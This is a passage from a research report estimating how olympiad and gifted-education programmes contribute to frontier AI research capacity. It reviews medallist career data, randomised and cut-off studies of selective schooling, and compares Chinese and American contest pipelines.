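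The evidence is thinnest for the IOI, the olympiad closest to AI. Its alumni won only 10 prizes in total, while IMO alumni won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad alumni. The IOI began in 1989, so even its first contestants are only in their fifties. IOI gold medallists were about 17 times as likely to win a prize as alumni of the ten leading universities, silver medallists 4 times and bronze medallists 6 times. Bronze medallists are unlikely to be better scientists than silver medallists, so their higher figure is probably due to chance.

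Doctorates have a similar weakness as a measure. Agarwal and colleagues looked up the 100 best scorers at each of the five olympiads in 2000 and found that 58% had a doctorate, compared with 44% of SMPY's top 1 in 10,000. The share was 65% for mathematics but only 46% for informatics. Some informatics contestants with no recorded doctorate may have become engineers at technology companies, which often don't require one. Others may have a doctorate that the researchers missed, because they counted anyone they couldn't trace as having none. They also counted law degrees as doctorates, which makes the figures a less useful measure of research careers.

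A low rate of prizes or doctorates among IOI medallists therefore does not show that they contribute little to AI. Measuring their contribution requires data on their jobs.

### Where medallists work

Agarwal and Gaule (2020) have the most careful data on occupations, though their sample ends with the contestants of 2000. They searched online for all 2,272 IMO medallists in the sample. Of those from high-income countries, 26% worked in university mathematics, 11% in other academic fields and 19% in industry. About 44% had no online profile, and excluding them would raise the share in academia from 37% to 66%.

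In April 2026 Deedy Das, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, released a much larger and more recent count. It covers about 18,000 medallists from the mathematics, informatics and physics olympiads of the past 25 years, of whom Das traced about half. A Weibo post by 美国创业者 (2026), *世界上最聪明的孩子长大后都做了些什么?*, reproduces the results for those who had finished university:

| Occupation | Share of traced graduates |
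|---|---|
| Academia | 36% |
| Software and technology | 22% |
| Finance | 12% |
| Founders of companies | 5% |
| Other | 26% |

Google was the largest employer, with 6%. The trading firm Jane Street employed 47 medallists, OpenAI 38 and Anthropic 15.

*IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI, explains two serious gaps in Das's sample. Das had great difficulty tracing Chinese names, so medallists from China, the most successful country at the IMO, are almost absent. The researcher Kareem Carr also pointed out that successful people leave more traces online, which makes the traced half look better than the whole. Das accepts this but thinks the general conclusion would stand.

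Of the medallists each study could trace, two-thirds were academics in Agarwal and Gaule's data and just over a third in Das's. Part of the difference must come from the samples, since Das included informatics and physics and covered younger people. But there are other signs of a move away from academia. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, the blogger xquant traced IMO gold medallists by hand and found that the share who took doctorates fell from 75–95% in the late 1990s to 60–80% in the early 2010s. These levels are probably too high, because academics are easy to find online, but that alone would not explain the fall. The blogger's best guess is that jobs in technology and finance had become more attractive.

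For China, the best available figures come from an informal count by a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, summarised in the QbitAI article. The count covers members of the Chinese and American IMO teams from 2006 to 2016. Of 43 Chinese contestants, 39 took doctorates, 31 of them in mathematics and only four in computer science. Twenty held academic posts, seven worked for trading firms and five worked for technology companies. Americans who left academia usually did so straight after their first degree, while the Chinese who went into trading all finished a doctorate first. The count may have missed some Chinese contestants, even allowing for those who competed more than once, because eleven teams of six make 66 places. Most of these contestants chose their subject before the current AI boom, and more recent teams may choose differently.

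None of these counts shows exactly how many medallists do frontier AI research, but Das's gives a rough range. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ 53 of about 9,000 traced medallists, or 0.6%. If every medallist at Google also worked on frontier models, which is certainly an overestimate, the share would be just under 7%. Including other laboratories would raise these shares somewhat.

A country can send at most ten people a year to the IMO and IOI combined, or 100 in a decade. At Das's rates, between one and seven of them would become frontier AI researchers. Members of the Chinese and American teams are stronger than the average medallist, so their rate may be higher, but even tripling it would raise the upper figure to only about 20. One of those 20 could found the next leading laboratory, and the stories of famous alumni show how much that would matter. But if olympiad training adds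 many researchers, most of them must come from the thousands of pupils who train each year and never make the team, and the international results don't cover those pupils.

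## Separating what a programme adds from whom it selects

To separate a programme's effect from the effect of selection, researchers have to work out how its pupils would have fared without it. Nobody can observe that, so they estimate it from pupils outside the programme who are as similar as possible.

New York's exam schools are public high schools that admit pupils by a competitive test. *The Impact of Attending a School with High-Achieving Peers* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2013) reports that 84% of pupils from Stuyvesant, the most selective of these schools, went on to a four-year college, compared with 32% of pupils in the city as a whole. Of the city's pupils who reached Harvard, Princeton or Yale, 64% had attended one of three exam schools. These schools had chosen some of the city's best pupils at about 14, so the 52-point gap in college entry combines the selection effect and the programme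 effect in unknown proportions.

Comparing the same pupils before and after a programme doesn't remove the selection problem. Bui, Craig and Imberman (2012) examined the fifth-grade scores of American pupils who were in gifted classes by seventh grade. These pupils were well ahead and improving before the programme began. Schools tend to pick children whose scores are already rising, so a before-and-after comparison includes progress that some of them would have made in any class.

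### A randomised trial with 620 students

The most reliable way to form two similar groups is to assign people by lottery. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) did this with 620 teenagers from 44 countries, most of them nominated by national olympiad organisations. The students were 16 or 17 on average and had nearly five years' experience of mathematics contests.

Agarwal and Gaule sorted most of them into groups of four with similar scores on a selection test. Two students from each group, chosen at random, got a free place on an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. The course had a weekly live class and marked homework, and took four to five hours a week. It came from Art of Problem Solving, an American company that has taught most recent members of the US IMO team. The other two students got the course textbook and a study plan.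 All the students could sit the same exam about 20 weeks after the start, with $500 prizes for roughly the top third.

Students with a place on the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the group past about 6% of the others. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be between about 0.02 and 0.31 standard deviations. The trial measures what teaching adds to a good textbook, so the gain over no help might be larger.

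Many students hardly used their place. About half did a week's work or less, and only 15% stayed active to the end. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that full engagement would raise scores by 0.66 standard deviations. The two results are linked by

effect of being offered a place = effect of full engagement × average rise in engagement

Dividing 0.16 by 0.66 gives 0.24, so the offer must have raised engagement by about 24% of a full course. In the company's records, students with a place were active for an average of 1.06 months out of about 4.5, which is also about 24%.

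This calculation assumes that the offer affected scores only through engagement, which the company measured mainly by completed problem sets. If some students learned from the live classes but handed in no work, the figure of 0.66 is too high. The calculation also assumes that every month of work adds the same amount. Any error in the 0.16 becomes about four times as large in the 0.66.

A government can't use the larger figure to predict what would happen if it made everyone finish the course, because students who gave up might have gained less from continuing. Comparing those who finished with those who gave up would be worse, since students with higher scores on the selection test tended to keep going longer. An analyst who wants the effect of offering a course to a whole group should use 0.16.

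About 40% of students missed the final exam, and Agarwal and Gaule gave them a score of zero. The benefit remained statistically significant when they instead assumed that absentees would have matched the middle of the self-study group, but fell just short of significance when they assumed that absentees would have outscored three-quarters of that group. Agarwal and Gaule co-founded the charity that ran the trial, but they registered their main analysis in advance, and an outside mathematician marked the exams without seeing names.

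### What happened at the IMO

Thirty-nine of the students competed in the next IMO, about 22 from the self-study group and 17 from the course, so the course did not help students get there. Among those who competed, students from the course scored 2.8 points more on the combinatorics problems than the self-study group, which averaged 6. They did no better in algebra, geometry or number theory.

That is rare experimental evidence that training improves results at the highest level of school mathematics, but it rests on only 39 contestants, so the true gain in combinatorics could be under half a point or over five. The comparison is also less reliable than the main one, because national selectors, rather than a lottery, chose who went to the IMO from each group.

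Among earlier contestants, the chance of a mathematics doctorate rose by about one percentage point with each extra IMO point. A high score predicts a doctorate partly because it reflects ability, persistence and years of interest in mathematics. A course that teaches counting techniques can raise the score without changing any of these, so this gain does not show that the course raises the chance of a doctorate by two or three points.

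The effect may also vary between students. Those who had scored above the median on the selection test gained 0.25 standard deviations from the offer, while those below it gained almost nothing. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but it suggests that advanced training might help the strongest students more, even within such a select group.

### School lotteries

Some schools hold a lottery when too many qualified pupils apply, which allows a randomised comparison without a special trial. Bui, Craig and Imberman (2014), in *Is Gifted Education a Bright Idea?*, studied lotteries for places at elite American schools for gifted pupils. Most of the losers attended gifted programmes elsewhere. The winners had better teachers than the losers, and classmates who scored a standard deviation higher, but they did better only in science. In an earlier study of lotteries for selective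 middle schools in China, Zhang found no gain in achievement.

These results measure the effect of attending a very strong school rather than a reasonably good one. They do not show what would happen to a gifted child who had no suitable teaching.

### Comparing pupils on either side of an admission cut-off

Most selective schools don't use lotteries, but many admit everyone above a certain score. Researchers can then compare pupils who just passed with those who just failed, as with the IMO contestants on either side of the medal cutoff. If later results jump at that score, admission probably caused the jump. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. If some pupils turn down their places, researchers can divide the jump in results by the jump in attendance, much as in the calculation for the online course.

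Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak (2012), in *The Elite Illusion*, applied the method to three exam schools in Boston and three in New York. At each Boston cut-off, the average earlier score of a pupil's classmates jumped by about half a standard deviation, but pupils' own later results on state tests barely changed. Across the New York schools, the effect on English scores was about 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.02. The Boston data showed no overall gain on the SAT or in college entry. English scores in tenth grade rose, especially among black and Hispanic pupils, but lower scores in earlier grades partly offset this.

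In New York, Dobbie and Fryer found that pupils who just qualified for Brooklyn Tech were 2.3 percentage points less likely to graduate from a four-year college than those who just missed. At Stuyvesant there was no clear difference, and the data rule out a gain of more than 2.5 points. The results for college entry were nearly identical, so almost none of the 52-point gap between Stuyvesant and the rest of the city seems to come from the school, at least for pupils near the cut-off.

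What these estimates mean depends on where the pupils would otherwise have gone. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues worked this out for pupils who would attend a school if it offered them a place. The Boston figures are for those who applied in seventh grade:

| Cut-off | Would otherwise attend an ordinary public school | Would otherwise attend another of the exam schools |
|---|---|---|
| O'Bryant, Boston | 100% | 0% |
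| Latin Academy, Boston | 16% | 83% |
| Latin School, Boston | 3% | 97% |
| Brooklyn Tech, New York | 86% | 8% |
| Bronx Science, New York | 72% | 23% |
| Stuyvesant, New York | 12% | 82% |

Applicants who just miss the cut-off for Stuyvesant or Latin School mostly go to another elite school. An estimated effect of zero there shows that the top school adds little beyond what the next one offers, but it doesn't show that selective schooling in general achieves nothing. The O'Bryant and Brooklyn Tech cut-offs come closer to testing the effect of selective schooling in general, and the gains there were also small.

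As with the IMO medals, the method does not measure any benefit that pupils on both sides of the cutoff share, such as what they learned while preparing for the entrance exam.

Bui and colleagues found that ordinary gifted classes in the United States neither helped nor harmed pupils at the cut-off in the short run, even though these pupils had stronger classmates and a more advanced curriculum. One possible reason is that a child who was top of a regular class becomes discouraged near the bottom of a gifted one.

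### Elite schools and top classes in China

The Chinese evidence is more mixed. *The achievement and course-taking effects of magnet schools* (Dee and Lan, 2015) found no meaningful academic gain from elite high schools in one city. *Magnet High Schools and Academic Performance in China* (Park, Shi and colleagues, 2015) found that the best schools in rural counties of western China significantly raised scores on the college entrance exam. Perhaps the results differ because the alternative schools in those counties were much weaker.

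Top classes within a school appear to help pupils more than elite schools do. According to *Elite schools, magnet classes, and academic performances*, which uses data from one rural county, narrowly getting into an elite school had little effect on college entrance exam scores, but narrowly getting into a selective class raised them by 0.435 standard deviations. *The Long-Run Educational Benefits of High-Achieving Classrooms* covers a large selective high school where pupils in the top classes had stronger classmates, different teachers and faster lessons. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, and their chance of entering an elite university by 17 percentage points.

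These are the largest gains in any of the cut-off studies, but the benefit to the country is probably smaller than the benefit to the pupils. Elite universities have a limited number of places, so when one pupil gets in, another usually does not. In the rural county, better teachers had only about 40% as large an effect as stronger classmates, and a school that puts its best pupils in one class removes them from the others. If pupils in the ordinary classes do worse as a result, the gap at the cut-off includes their loss as well as the top class's gain.

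Another limitation is that China's college entrance exam tests the ordinary curriculum, whereas competition classes teach olympiad problems. A gain in exam scores is therefore indirect evidence of a gain in olympiad problem-solving.

### Why the ablest pupils might gain more

SMPY's founder, Julian Stanley, and the psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1963 that the cut-off method demonstrates an effect only for "a very narrow band of talent". A pupil who only just qualifies for a selective school is among its weakest and may find the lessons too hard. A pupil far above the cut-off might benefit much more.

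Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues tried to check this in Boston. An entrance exam is an imperfect measure, so some very able children score near the cut-off after a bad day. The researchers looked separately at applicants whose earlier state test scores were in the top quarter, and again found no consistent gain. These applicants had earlier scores well above the average for pupils already at the exam schools.

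Angrist and Rokkanen (2013), in *Wanna Get Away?*, estimated effects further from the cut-off. They compared ninth-grade applicants with similar backgrounds and earlier test scores but different admission scores. Once they controlled for these factors, the admission score did little to predict later results, so they could treat it as nearly random. Pupils who easily qualified for Latin School gained little from going there. Applicants who fell well short of O'Bryant, the least selective school, would have gained nearly a fifth of a standard deviation in English if it had admitted them.

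Weaker applicants seem to gain more from Boston's exam schools, while the online course seems to have helped stronger students more. These findings may be compatible. Exam schools mostly teach a demanding version of the normal curriculum, which very able pupils could probably master elsewhere, whereas few schools teach advanced combinatorics. State tests may also be too easy to detect what the best pupils learn. None of these studies gives a separate estimate for the top 1 in 10,000, a much narrower group than the top quarter of Boston's applicants.

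### Grade skipping and matched comparisons

Without a lottery or a cut-off, researchers can match each participant with similar people who did not take part. In 2013 Gregory Park and SMPY's two directors, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, used this method to study grade skipping. From 3,467 SMPY participants in the top 1%, they matched 363 grade skippers with 657 non-skippers who had similar test scores and backgrounds. The grade skippers were more likely to earn advanced STEM degrees and to publish STEM research. A 2016 feature in *Nature* reported that they were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent. The pattern was weaker among women, who more often chose medicine or law.

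This is the best evidence that anything done for gifted pupils affects their careers decades later, but matching can adjust only for recorded differences. Families who ask a school to move a child up may also push harder in other ways, and a teacher may agree only if the child seems unusually driven.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the grade skippers were highly driven, compared with a quarter of the other students, and that being highly driven doubles the chance of earning a doctorate. The skippers would then earn 20% more doctorates (1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2) even if skipping had no effect. This hidden difference would explain a third of the 60%, so explaining all of it would take a much larger difference.

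Skipping a grade also brings people into research sooner. The grade skippers published their first papers younger, and the extra time could explain part of their lead in citations by age 50. For a forecast with a fixed date, an earlier start is a gain even if the person's eventual ability is unchanged. Grade skipping also costs a school very little.

### Finding children whom schools miss

A programme can also add researchers by reaching children who would otherwise get no help. Suppose a child with good schools and ambitious parents has an 8% chance of becoming a researcher without the programme and a 10% chance with it. An equally able child in a poor district might have a 2% chance without it and a 10% chance with it. With these invented figures, giving a place to the second child adds four times as much to the expected number of researchers.

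Many schools rely on parents and teachers to nominate children for gifted classes. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large American school district that began testing every second grader instead. The admission standard stayed the same, but the share of disadvantaged pupils who qualified as gifted rose by 180%. Parents and teachers had been overlooking many able children, particularly those from poor families.

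Finding these children doesn't guarantee that a gifted class will help them. In *Does Gifted Education Work for Which Students?*, Card and Giuliano examined separate gifted classrooms that admitted some pupils by IQ and others for ranking highest on school tests. Pupils who just met the IQ threshold did no better in reading or mathematics by the end of fourth grade. Those admitted on their test rank gained in both subjects, and the gains were concentrated among lower-income, black and Hispanic pupils. The method of selection therefore affects how much a programme adds.

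In the best-known study of missed talent, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked American patents to tax records and found that children of parents in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in third-grade mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same field. The researchers called the missing inventors "lost Einsteins" and calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families.

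The fourfold figure measures the gap, not what a programme could achieve, because no test or summer school gives a child the neighbours, parents and contacts of a future inventor. But the research suggests that a laboratory visit or a mentor in the right field might help some children more than harder problems would. In research on mathematics teachers who act as mentors, Calaway concludes that many exceptional American pupils have no mentor and that modest investments could reach them.

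The potential is greater in poorer countries. About 90% of young people live in developing economies, according to F&D's *The Economics of Talent* (2025), but most Nobel Prizes in science go to people born in the United States, Europe or Japan. One 16-year-old in the 2026 trial lived in the southern Philippines, two to three days by ferry from the national olympiad training in Manila. An online course removes the journey, but the estimated gains in the trial were smaller for students outside capital cities and for those from countries with weaker olympiad records, though the differences could be due to chance. Access alone may not be enough for students with no teacher or friends to keep them going.

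### A range for the programme effect

A reasonable range for the effect on test results is 0 to 0.4 standard deviations, with 0.16 as a central value for specialised training. The zero comes from the American exam schools and the upper end from the selective classes in rural China. The range excludes the 0.66 for full engagement because it applies only to students who do all the work.

An estimate of research capacity needs a number of people instead. If ability follows a bell curve and a researcher must be above a certain level, a gain for everyone pushes some extra people over the line. The table shows how many, for a standard that 10% or 1% of the selected pupils would reach without the programme:

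| Gain in standard deviations | If 10% would reach the standard anyway | Share due to the programme | If 1% would reach it anyway | Share due to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.16 | 13% | 24% | 1.5% | 34% |
| 0.435 | 20% | 50% | 2.9% | 66% |

A small average gain can therefore matter quite a lot at the top. But the table is based on the generous assumption that the whole gain lasts into adulthood and carries over from exams to research. If only half of the 0.16 gain lasts and carries over, the 10% rises to 11.5%, and the programme accounts for 13% of successful alumni.

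Without better evidence on a particular programme, an analyst could attribute between 0 and 50% of its alumni's success to it, with a central estimate of 10–25%. If 20 alumni become frontier researchers, the programme would have added two to five of them, and at most ten. These percentages are a judgement based on exam results, because no one has measured the effect on careers. A programme that reaches children with no other support could add more.

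The first section's example was an invented country where an assumed 10% of selected pupils would reach research level only because of the programme. If another 10% would have reached it anyway, the assumed effect is at the very top of the range, and the central estimate is about 1 to 3%. That would cut the country's gain from 12 fully equipped researchers to between one and four.

None of these studies measures an effect on AI research. The randomised trial and the cut-off studies follow pupils only to an exam or through college. The grade-skipping study reaches adult careers, but these mostly took shape before modern AI. The students in the 2026 trial will be in their late twenties by the mid-2030s, when someone could count the AI researchers among them. But the trial has only 310 people in each group, and it would need more than 7,000 in each to have a good chance of detecting a rise from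 1% to 1.5% in the share who become AI researchers.

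## Comparing how China and the United States select and train gifted pupils

China and the United States both enter very large numbers of pupils in contests and select national teams of four to six. They differ most in how they train pupils between those two stages. A successful Chinese pupil may spend years in a special class, with a university place as the reward. A successful American usually stays in ordinary lessons and trains in the evenings, at a summer camp or with a paid tutor. The estimate uses the number of pupils at one chosen stage, so an analyst has to find stages that correspond in the two countries.

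### China's competition classes

Wu's estimate of 100,000 pupils a year, published in the Financial Times in February 2026, covers classes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Jacobs, in *China is training geniuses to compete in math, science and AI*, a summary of Wu's article, adds that the most talented pupils increasingly choose computer science and many classes now have "AI" in their names.

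The experience of individual schools gives a rough check on the figure. At Qian's high school in Hangzhou, at least 400 pupils entered olympiad training. If they all count and were a single year's intake, 250 such schools would supply 100,000 pupils. That is less than one school for each of China's more than 330 prefecture-level areas, the tier of government below the province. Wu's class had 50 pupils, which would imply 2,000 such classes. Both numbers are believable in a country where 12.9 million people sat the university entrance exam in 2026 (Beijing Review, *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams*, 2026). But if only the pupils who reach the national stage count, Qian's school would supply fewer than 30, and 250 such schools would supply fewer than 7,500.

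The classes prepare pupils for contests in each subject, from provincial rounds to a national final and then selection for the international team. The organisers scheduled the 2026 mathematics final for 23 to 30 November in Guangzhou. According to the Russian newspaper *Uchitelskaya Gazeta* (2026), the final also draws contestants from Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Russia, so counting all entrants would overstate the number from mainland schools.

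China's best pupils do extremely well. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the country's team of four won three golds and a silver, and Xu Qiwen of Nanjing Foreign Language School had the highest score among nearly 400 contestants, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

Children start learning long before they reach these classes, and families pay for much of the early training. Xinhua's *Chinese youth learning to think with AI* (2026) describes shopping-mall tutoring centres where children progress from LEGO kits to robotics and simple programming. Wang Hansen, an eighth-grader from Jiangsu, started with Scratch, a visual programming language for children, in second grade. He moved to Python in fifth grade and C++ in middle school. He was one of nearly 8,000 finalists in a national AI contest that about 170,000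 pupils entered. CNA's *China's AI talent race is starting younger* (2026) attributes the demand for early courses to the high pay AI specialists now receive.

### One pupil's path through Hangzhou

The following example takes an invented pupil, Lin, through the stages. The school figures come from Qian's account of Hangzhou, and the admission rules are those of 2026.

Lin starts contest mathematics in primary school. At that stage, some of Qian's classmates attended six mathematics tutoring classes a week. Just before middle school, at about 12, Lin takes a two-hour mathematics exam to join the school's coding team. More than 100 of the 650 new pupils get in. Two years later, about 15 remain, including Lin. Training has grown from half a day a week to a full day, in addition to school days that run from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m.

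At about 15, Lin needs a place at a good high school. Some 95,000 pupils in the city take the entrance exam each year, and the top school admits fewer than 300 of them through the exam. It admits another 300 through other routes, such as direct offers to the top ten pupils at certain middle schools. A good result in a provincial programming contest can also win a place. A pupil who spent weekends coding but won nothing still has to take the entrance exam, competing with others who spent that time preparing for it.

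Lin's contest result is good enough for admission to the new school, where Lin joins the 400 or more pupils training for olympiads in five subjects. Boarders' days last from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and before a big contest the training can replace ordinary lessons for weeks or months. Few of these pupils will reach the national stage.

Lin's last school year depends on contest results. A member of a national training team can get a university place without sitting the gaokao, the national entrance exam. A pupil who reached only the national stage may get some preference from certain universities. Everyone else takes the gaokao, which includes subjects that contest pupils have neglected, such as English and Chinese literature. According to Jacobs, most competition-class pupils are in this last group. Those who leave contest training later have less time to catch up. In 2022 Peking and Tsinghua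 universities together admitted only 0.16% of applicants in Zhejiang, Lin's province.

### How the government narrowed the university reward

Until a reform took effect in 2014, a first prize in a provincial contest could be enough to win a guaranteed university place. Under the Chinese government's current basic requirements for special types of university admission (*2026年普通高等学校部分特殊类型招生基本要求*), the only contest pupils who qualify are members of the national training teams. In recent years the five teams have had about 260 members in total, or roughly one for every 400 of Wu's 100,000 pupils.

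Membership gives a pupil the right to apply, but the university still decides whom to admit. It must hold its own assessment in person and may leave places empty if candidates are not good enough. Officials must also publish the names of qualified pupils so that others can object.

Under the 2026 rules, universities should in principle admit training-team members to the basic science that matches their contest. Wu, who won a chemistry prize and received a direct university place, chose journalism and was the only one in the class to turn down science. The new rules would normally have required Wu to study chemistry. This requirement could help or hinder AI capability. It keeps some talented pupils in science, but it also steers mathematics medallists towards a mathematics degree when some might have preferred computer science.

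The Strong Base Plan, which began in 2020, offers pupils with exceptional ability in basic subjects a second route. CCTV News (2026), part of China's state broadcaster, reports that 39 universities take part and admit several thousand students a year through it. Applicants apply to one university in April, sit the gaokao in June and take the university's own test by early July. The gaokao must make up at least 85% of the final score. Students generally cannot change subject afterwards, so the plan does not suit someone who wants to enter through physics and then move to a more fashionable department.

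In the plan's 2026 round, contest results counted for less. Beijing Normal University, South China University of Technology and Lanzhou University stopped letting contest winners qualify for the university test with lower gaokao scores. Xi'an Jiaotong and Tongji universities now make this exception only for olympiad gold medallists or first-prize winners. More universities instead reward an outstanding gaokao mark in a single subject. CCTV News presents these changes as a response to pupils who abandon ordinary lessons to pursue prizes.

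These changes weaken most pupils' incentive to take competition classes. If pupils join mainly for the chance of a university place, enrolment could fall even if the international teams remain as strong as they are now. An analyst should not assume that 100,000 pupils a year will keep joining until 2035.

### Early entry and special university classes

Chinese universities also recruit gifted pupils themselves. USTC's School of the Gifted Young admits most of its students early. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao founded Tsinghua's Yao Class for computer science undergraduates in 2005, and its students include olympiad medallists and top gaokao scorers. *Driving AI Excellence* (Zhao, 2025) presents the Yao Class and Peking University's Turing Class and General AI Class as models for the rest of the country.

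Some Yao Class students have already been through a competition class and an olympiad team, so their later success is weak evidence of what the Yao Class itself adds.

Shing-Tung Yau's programme starts much earlier, with Yau classes in secondary schools that teach more advanced mathematics from seventh grade. Its university stage, which Tsinghua launched in 2021, is an eight-year course that leads to a doctorate and lets pupils bypass the main entrance exams. Xing and Fan (2025), in *Mathematicians Selected from a Young Age*, report that Yau considers olympiad problems only a small part of mathematics and a poor way to train mathematicians. But schools still choose pupils for the classes with tests that require olympiad preparation in primary school. One mother in their article hoped that a Yau class would spare her son the endless contest problems, but learned that he would need them to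 get in.

A market for paid preparation has grown up around the classes, although Yau's college at Tsinghua disapproves of it. The end of new admissions in Beijing removes some of these early places, but the pupils affected are only about 12 years old, so the closures will hardly affect AI research before the mid-2030s.

Chinese universities are expanding AI education. More than 500 universities offer AI degrees, according to Zhao, and universities have set up over 60 AI colleges since 2017. Packer and Huang (2025) report in *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University has increased its undergraduate intake in AI and integrated circuits. Tsinghua has introduced 38 AI-related electives. But many leading universities have enrolled far more students without a matching increase in teachers, research funding or laboratories, so the number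 of AI graduates may grow faster than the number of capable researchers.

Sixth Tone's *China's '984.5' Upstarts Give Elite Schools a Run for Their Students* (2026) reports that some pupils with high enough scores for China's most famous universities now choose newer institutions that offer smaller classes and an earlier start in research. Counting only students at Tsinghua and Peking would miss these pupils.

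### The cost of the Chinese system, and its defenders

The drawback that affects most pupils is narrow schooling. Competition classes concentrate on one subject, so a pupil who misses a guaranteed place has to learn much of the normal curriculum quickly. Pupils at strong schools or with wealthy parents can usually recover. Many of Qian's former classmates who left the olympiad track went to Oxford or Cambridge, to an art academy, or into consulting or finance.

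Pupils at weaker schools have fewer alternatives. In 2024, Hangzhou's top two high schools each sent more than 140 pupils to Zhejiang University, the best university in the province, while the tenth-best high school sent 19. Qian also cites a 2021 study that found STEM students at China's non-elite universities gained almost no academic skills in four years, and many students' skills declined.

Qian also describes serious distress, including classmates who harmed themselves or needed long breaks from study. A teacher told Qian that the city now has one or two student suicides each semester. According to national data, China's suicide rate among people aged 15 to 24 rose between 2017 and 2021, to just over three per 100,000. One reader of Qian's essay replied that the American rate at that age is about four times as high. Most young people in the national data never trained for an olympiad,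 so the rate doesn't measure how much harm contest training does. Nobody seems to have compared pupils who train for contests with similar pupils who don't.

The pupils who drop out also matter for the estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 pupils train, and that training raises the chance of becoming a researcher from 10% to 15% for the best 30, which adds 1.5 researchers. Suppose it also lowers the chance from 2% to 1.8% for the other 370, because some end up at worse universities. That loses 0.74 researchers, about half the gain. A study of the finalists alone would then make the programme look about twice as effective as it is.

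Defenders reply that the classes teach pupils to think for themselves. Lou Tiancheng, who co-founded the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told Wu that competition classes encourage the self-directed learning needed for very hard problems, while the gaokao rewards memorisation. Wang Zihan, another former pupil, said the pressure had left him feeling able to take on any challenge. Wu remembers little chemistry but values the curiosity and discipline gained in the class. About a third of Wu's 50 classmates now hold senior positions at technology-related companies in China or the United States, and most of the others have also done well.

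This testimony comes mainly from people who succeeded, and Wu's classmates were already unusually able when the school chose them. Lou's point about learning is still plausible, because a contest problem that a teacher cannot solve probably resembles research more than an ordinary exam question does. The point could be true even if the system treats many of its pupils badly.

### The American contest ladder

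American pupils who want to reach the IMO start with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which the MAA has run since 1950. According to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, the AMC 8 is for pupils in eighth grade or below. The AMC 10 and AMC 12, which lead to the later rounds, are for pupils up to 10th and 12th grade respectively. Each has 25 multiple-choice questions to be answered in 75 minutes.

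Pupils can enter only through a school, college, maths club or learning centre that has registered as a host and paid a fee. If a pupil's school does not take part, the family must find another host nearby, so some able children never enter.

The best entrants move on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 harder questions in three hours. The MAA invites at least the top 5% from the AMC 12 and the top 2.5% from the AMC 10. It then combines the two results to select pupils for the national olympiad, the USAMO, or its junior version, the USAJMO:

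USAMO index = AMC 12 score + 20 × AIME score

One correct answer on the AIME is therefore worth more than three on the AMC 12, where each earns six points. About 11% of those who took the AIME in 2026 went on to one of the two olympiads, according to the MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026). Each olympiad has six problems over two days, and contestants must write full proofs.

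Ellison and Swanson (2016), in *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?*, give the approximate numbers at each stage in 2007, down to the summer training and the team itself:

| Stage | Pupils | Share who went on |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 | 100,000 | 8% |
| AIME | 8,000 | 6% |
| USAMO | 500 | 10% |
| Summer training | 50 | 12% |
| IMO team | 6 | – |

No American contest guarantees a university place, though a good result can strengthen an application. A pupil eliminated at the AIME has usually kept up with ordinary lessons and loses little. Because the reward is weaker, fewer American pupils probably train as hard as Lin.

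The MAA has tightened security to prevent leaks of its contests. In 2026 it held the two olympiads only at 29 official sites in the United States and Canada, which it chose so that 95% of contestants would be within 120 miles of their site. The trading firm Jane Street, a notable employer of former medallists, helped to pay for hotels and, in extreme cases, flights.

### Talent searches, selective schools and private training

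The largest American talent searches test more children than the AIME does, and at a younger age. Duke University's talent search, Duke TIP, reached 108,000 children in grades 4 to 7 in 2013. The seventh-graders could take the SAT or the ACT, another university entrance exam. Duke closed the programme after the pandemic began. Baylor University in Texas had run courses for gifted pupils for 38 years before it later started its own search with above-level tests, according to Baylor Magazine's *Talent Discovery*.

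Families pay for many of the summer courses, so free programmes matter for children whose parents cannot afford the fees. The Center for Talented Youth (CTY) at Johns Hopkins University ran one with Baltimore's public schools that served close to 3,000 children in just over a decade. CTY's *Alumni and Friends Newsletter* reports that changes in federal funding forced the city to halt the programme, and that CTY is asking donors for money to bring it back in the 2025–26 school year.

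The federal government spends very little on gifted education specifically. The Javits programme, which pays for research and school projects, received $16.5 million in the 2024 budget year, according to NECHE's *The Presidents FY2026 Budget Request for ED and Other Agencies* (2025). That is about 33 cents for each of the country's roughly 50 million public-school pupils. The administration proposed abolishing the programme in the 2026 budget. The National Association for Gifted Children objected in its *Statement on FY26 Federal Budget Proposal* that Javits is the only federal programme for gifted pupils. The Department of Education still invited new grant applications in April 2026, according to PRIA's *Uncle Sam Seeks Ideas for Super-Smart Kids* (2026), so the programme has survived for now.

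States and cities pay for most selective public schools, such as New York's Stuyvesant. These schools admit pupils for all of high school, which makes them the closest American counterpart to China's competition classes. But they teach a broad curriculum, and most of their pupils do not train for an olympiad.

Private companies supply much of the specialised training. The Russian School of Mathematics, an American tutoring company, reports that 84 of its pupils qualified for the 2026 AIME and 11 of them (13%) reached the next stage, compared with 11% of all AIME participants. Its pupils may have trained hard to qualify, but they then advanced at about the same rate as participants overall. Art of Problem Solving, which provided the course in the 2026 randomised trial, also runs a contest that offers another way to qualify for the AIME.

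### How unevenly American schools produce high scorers

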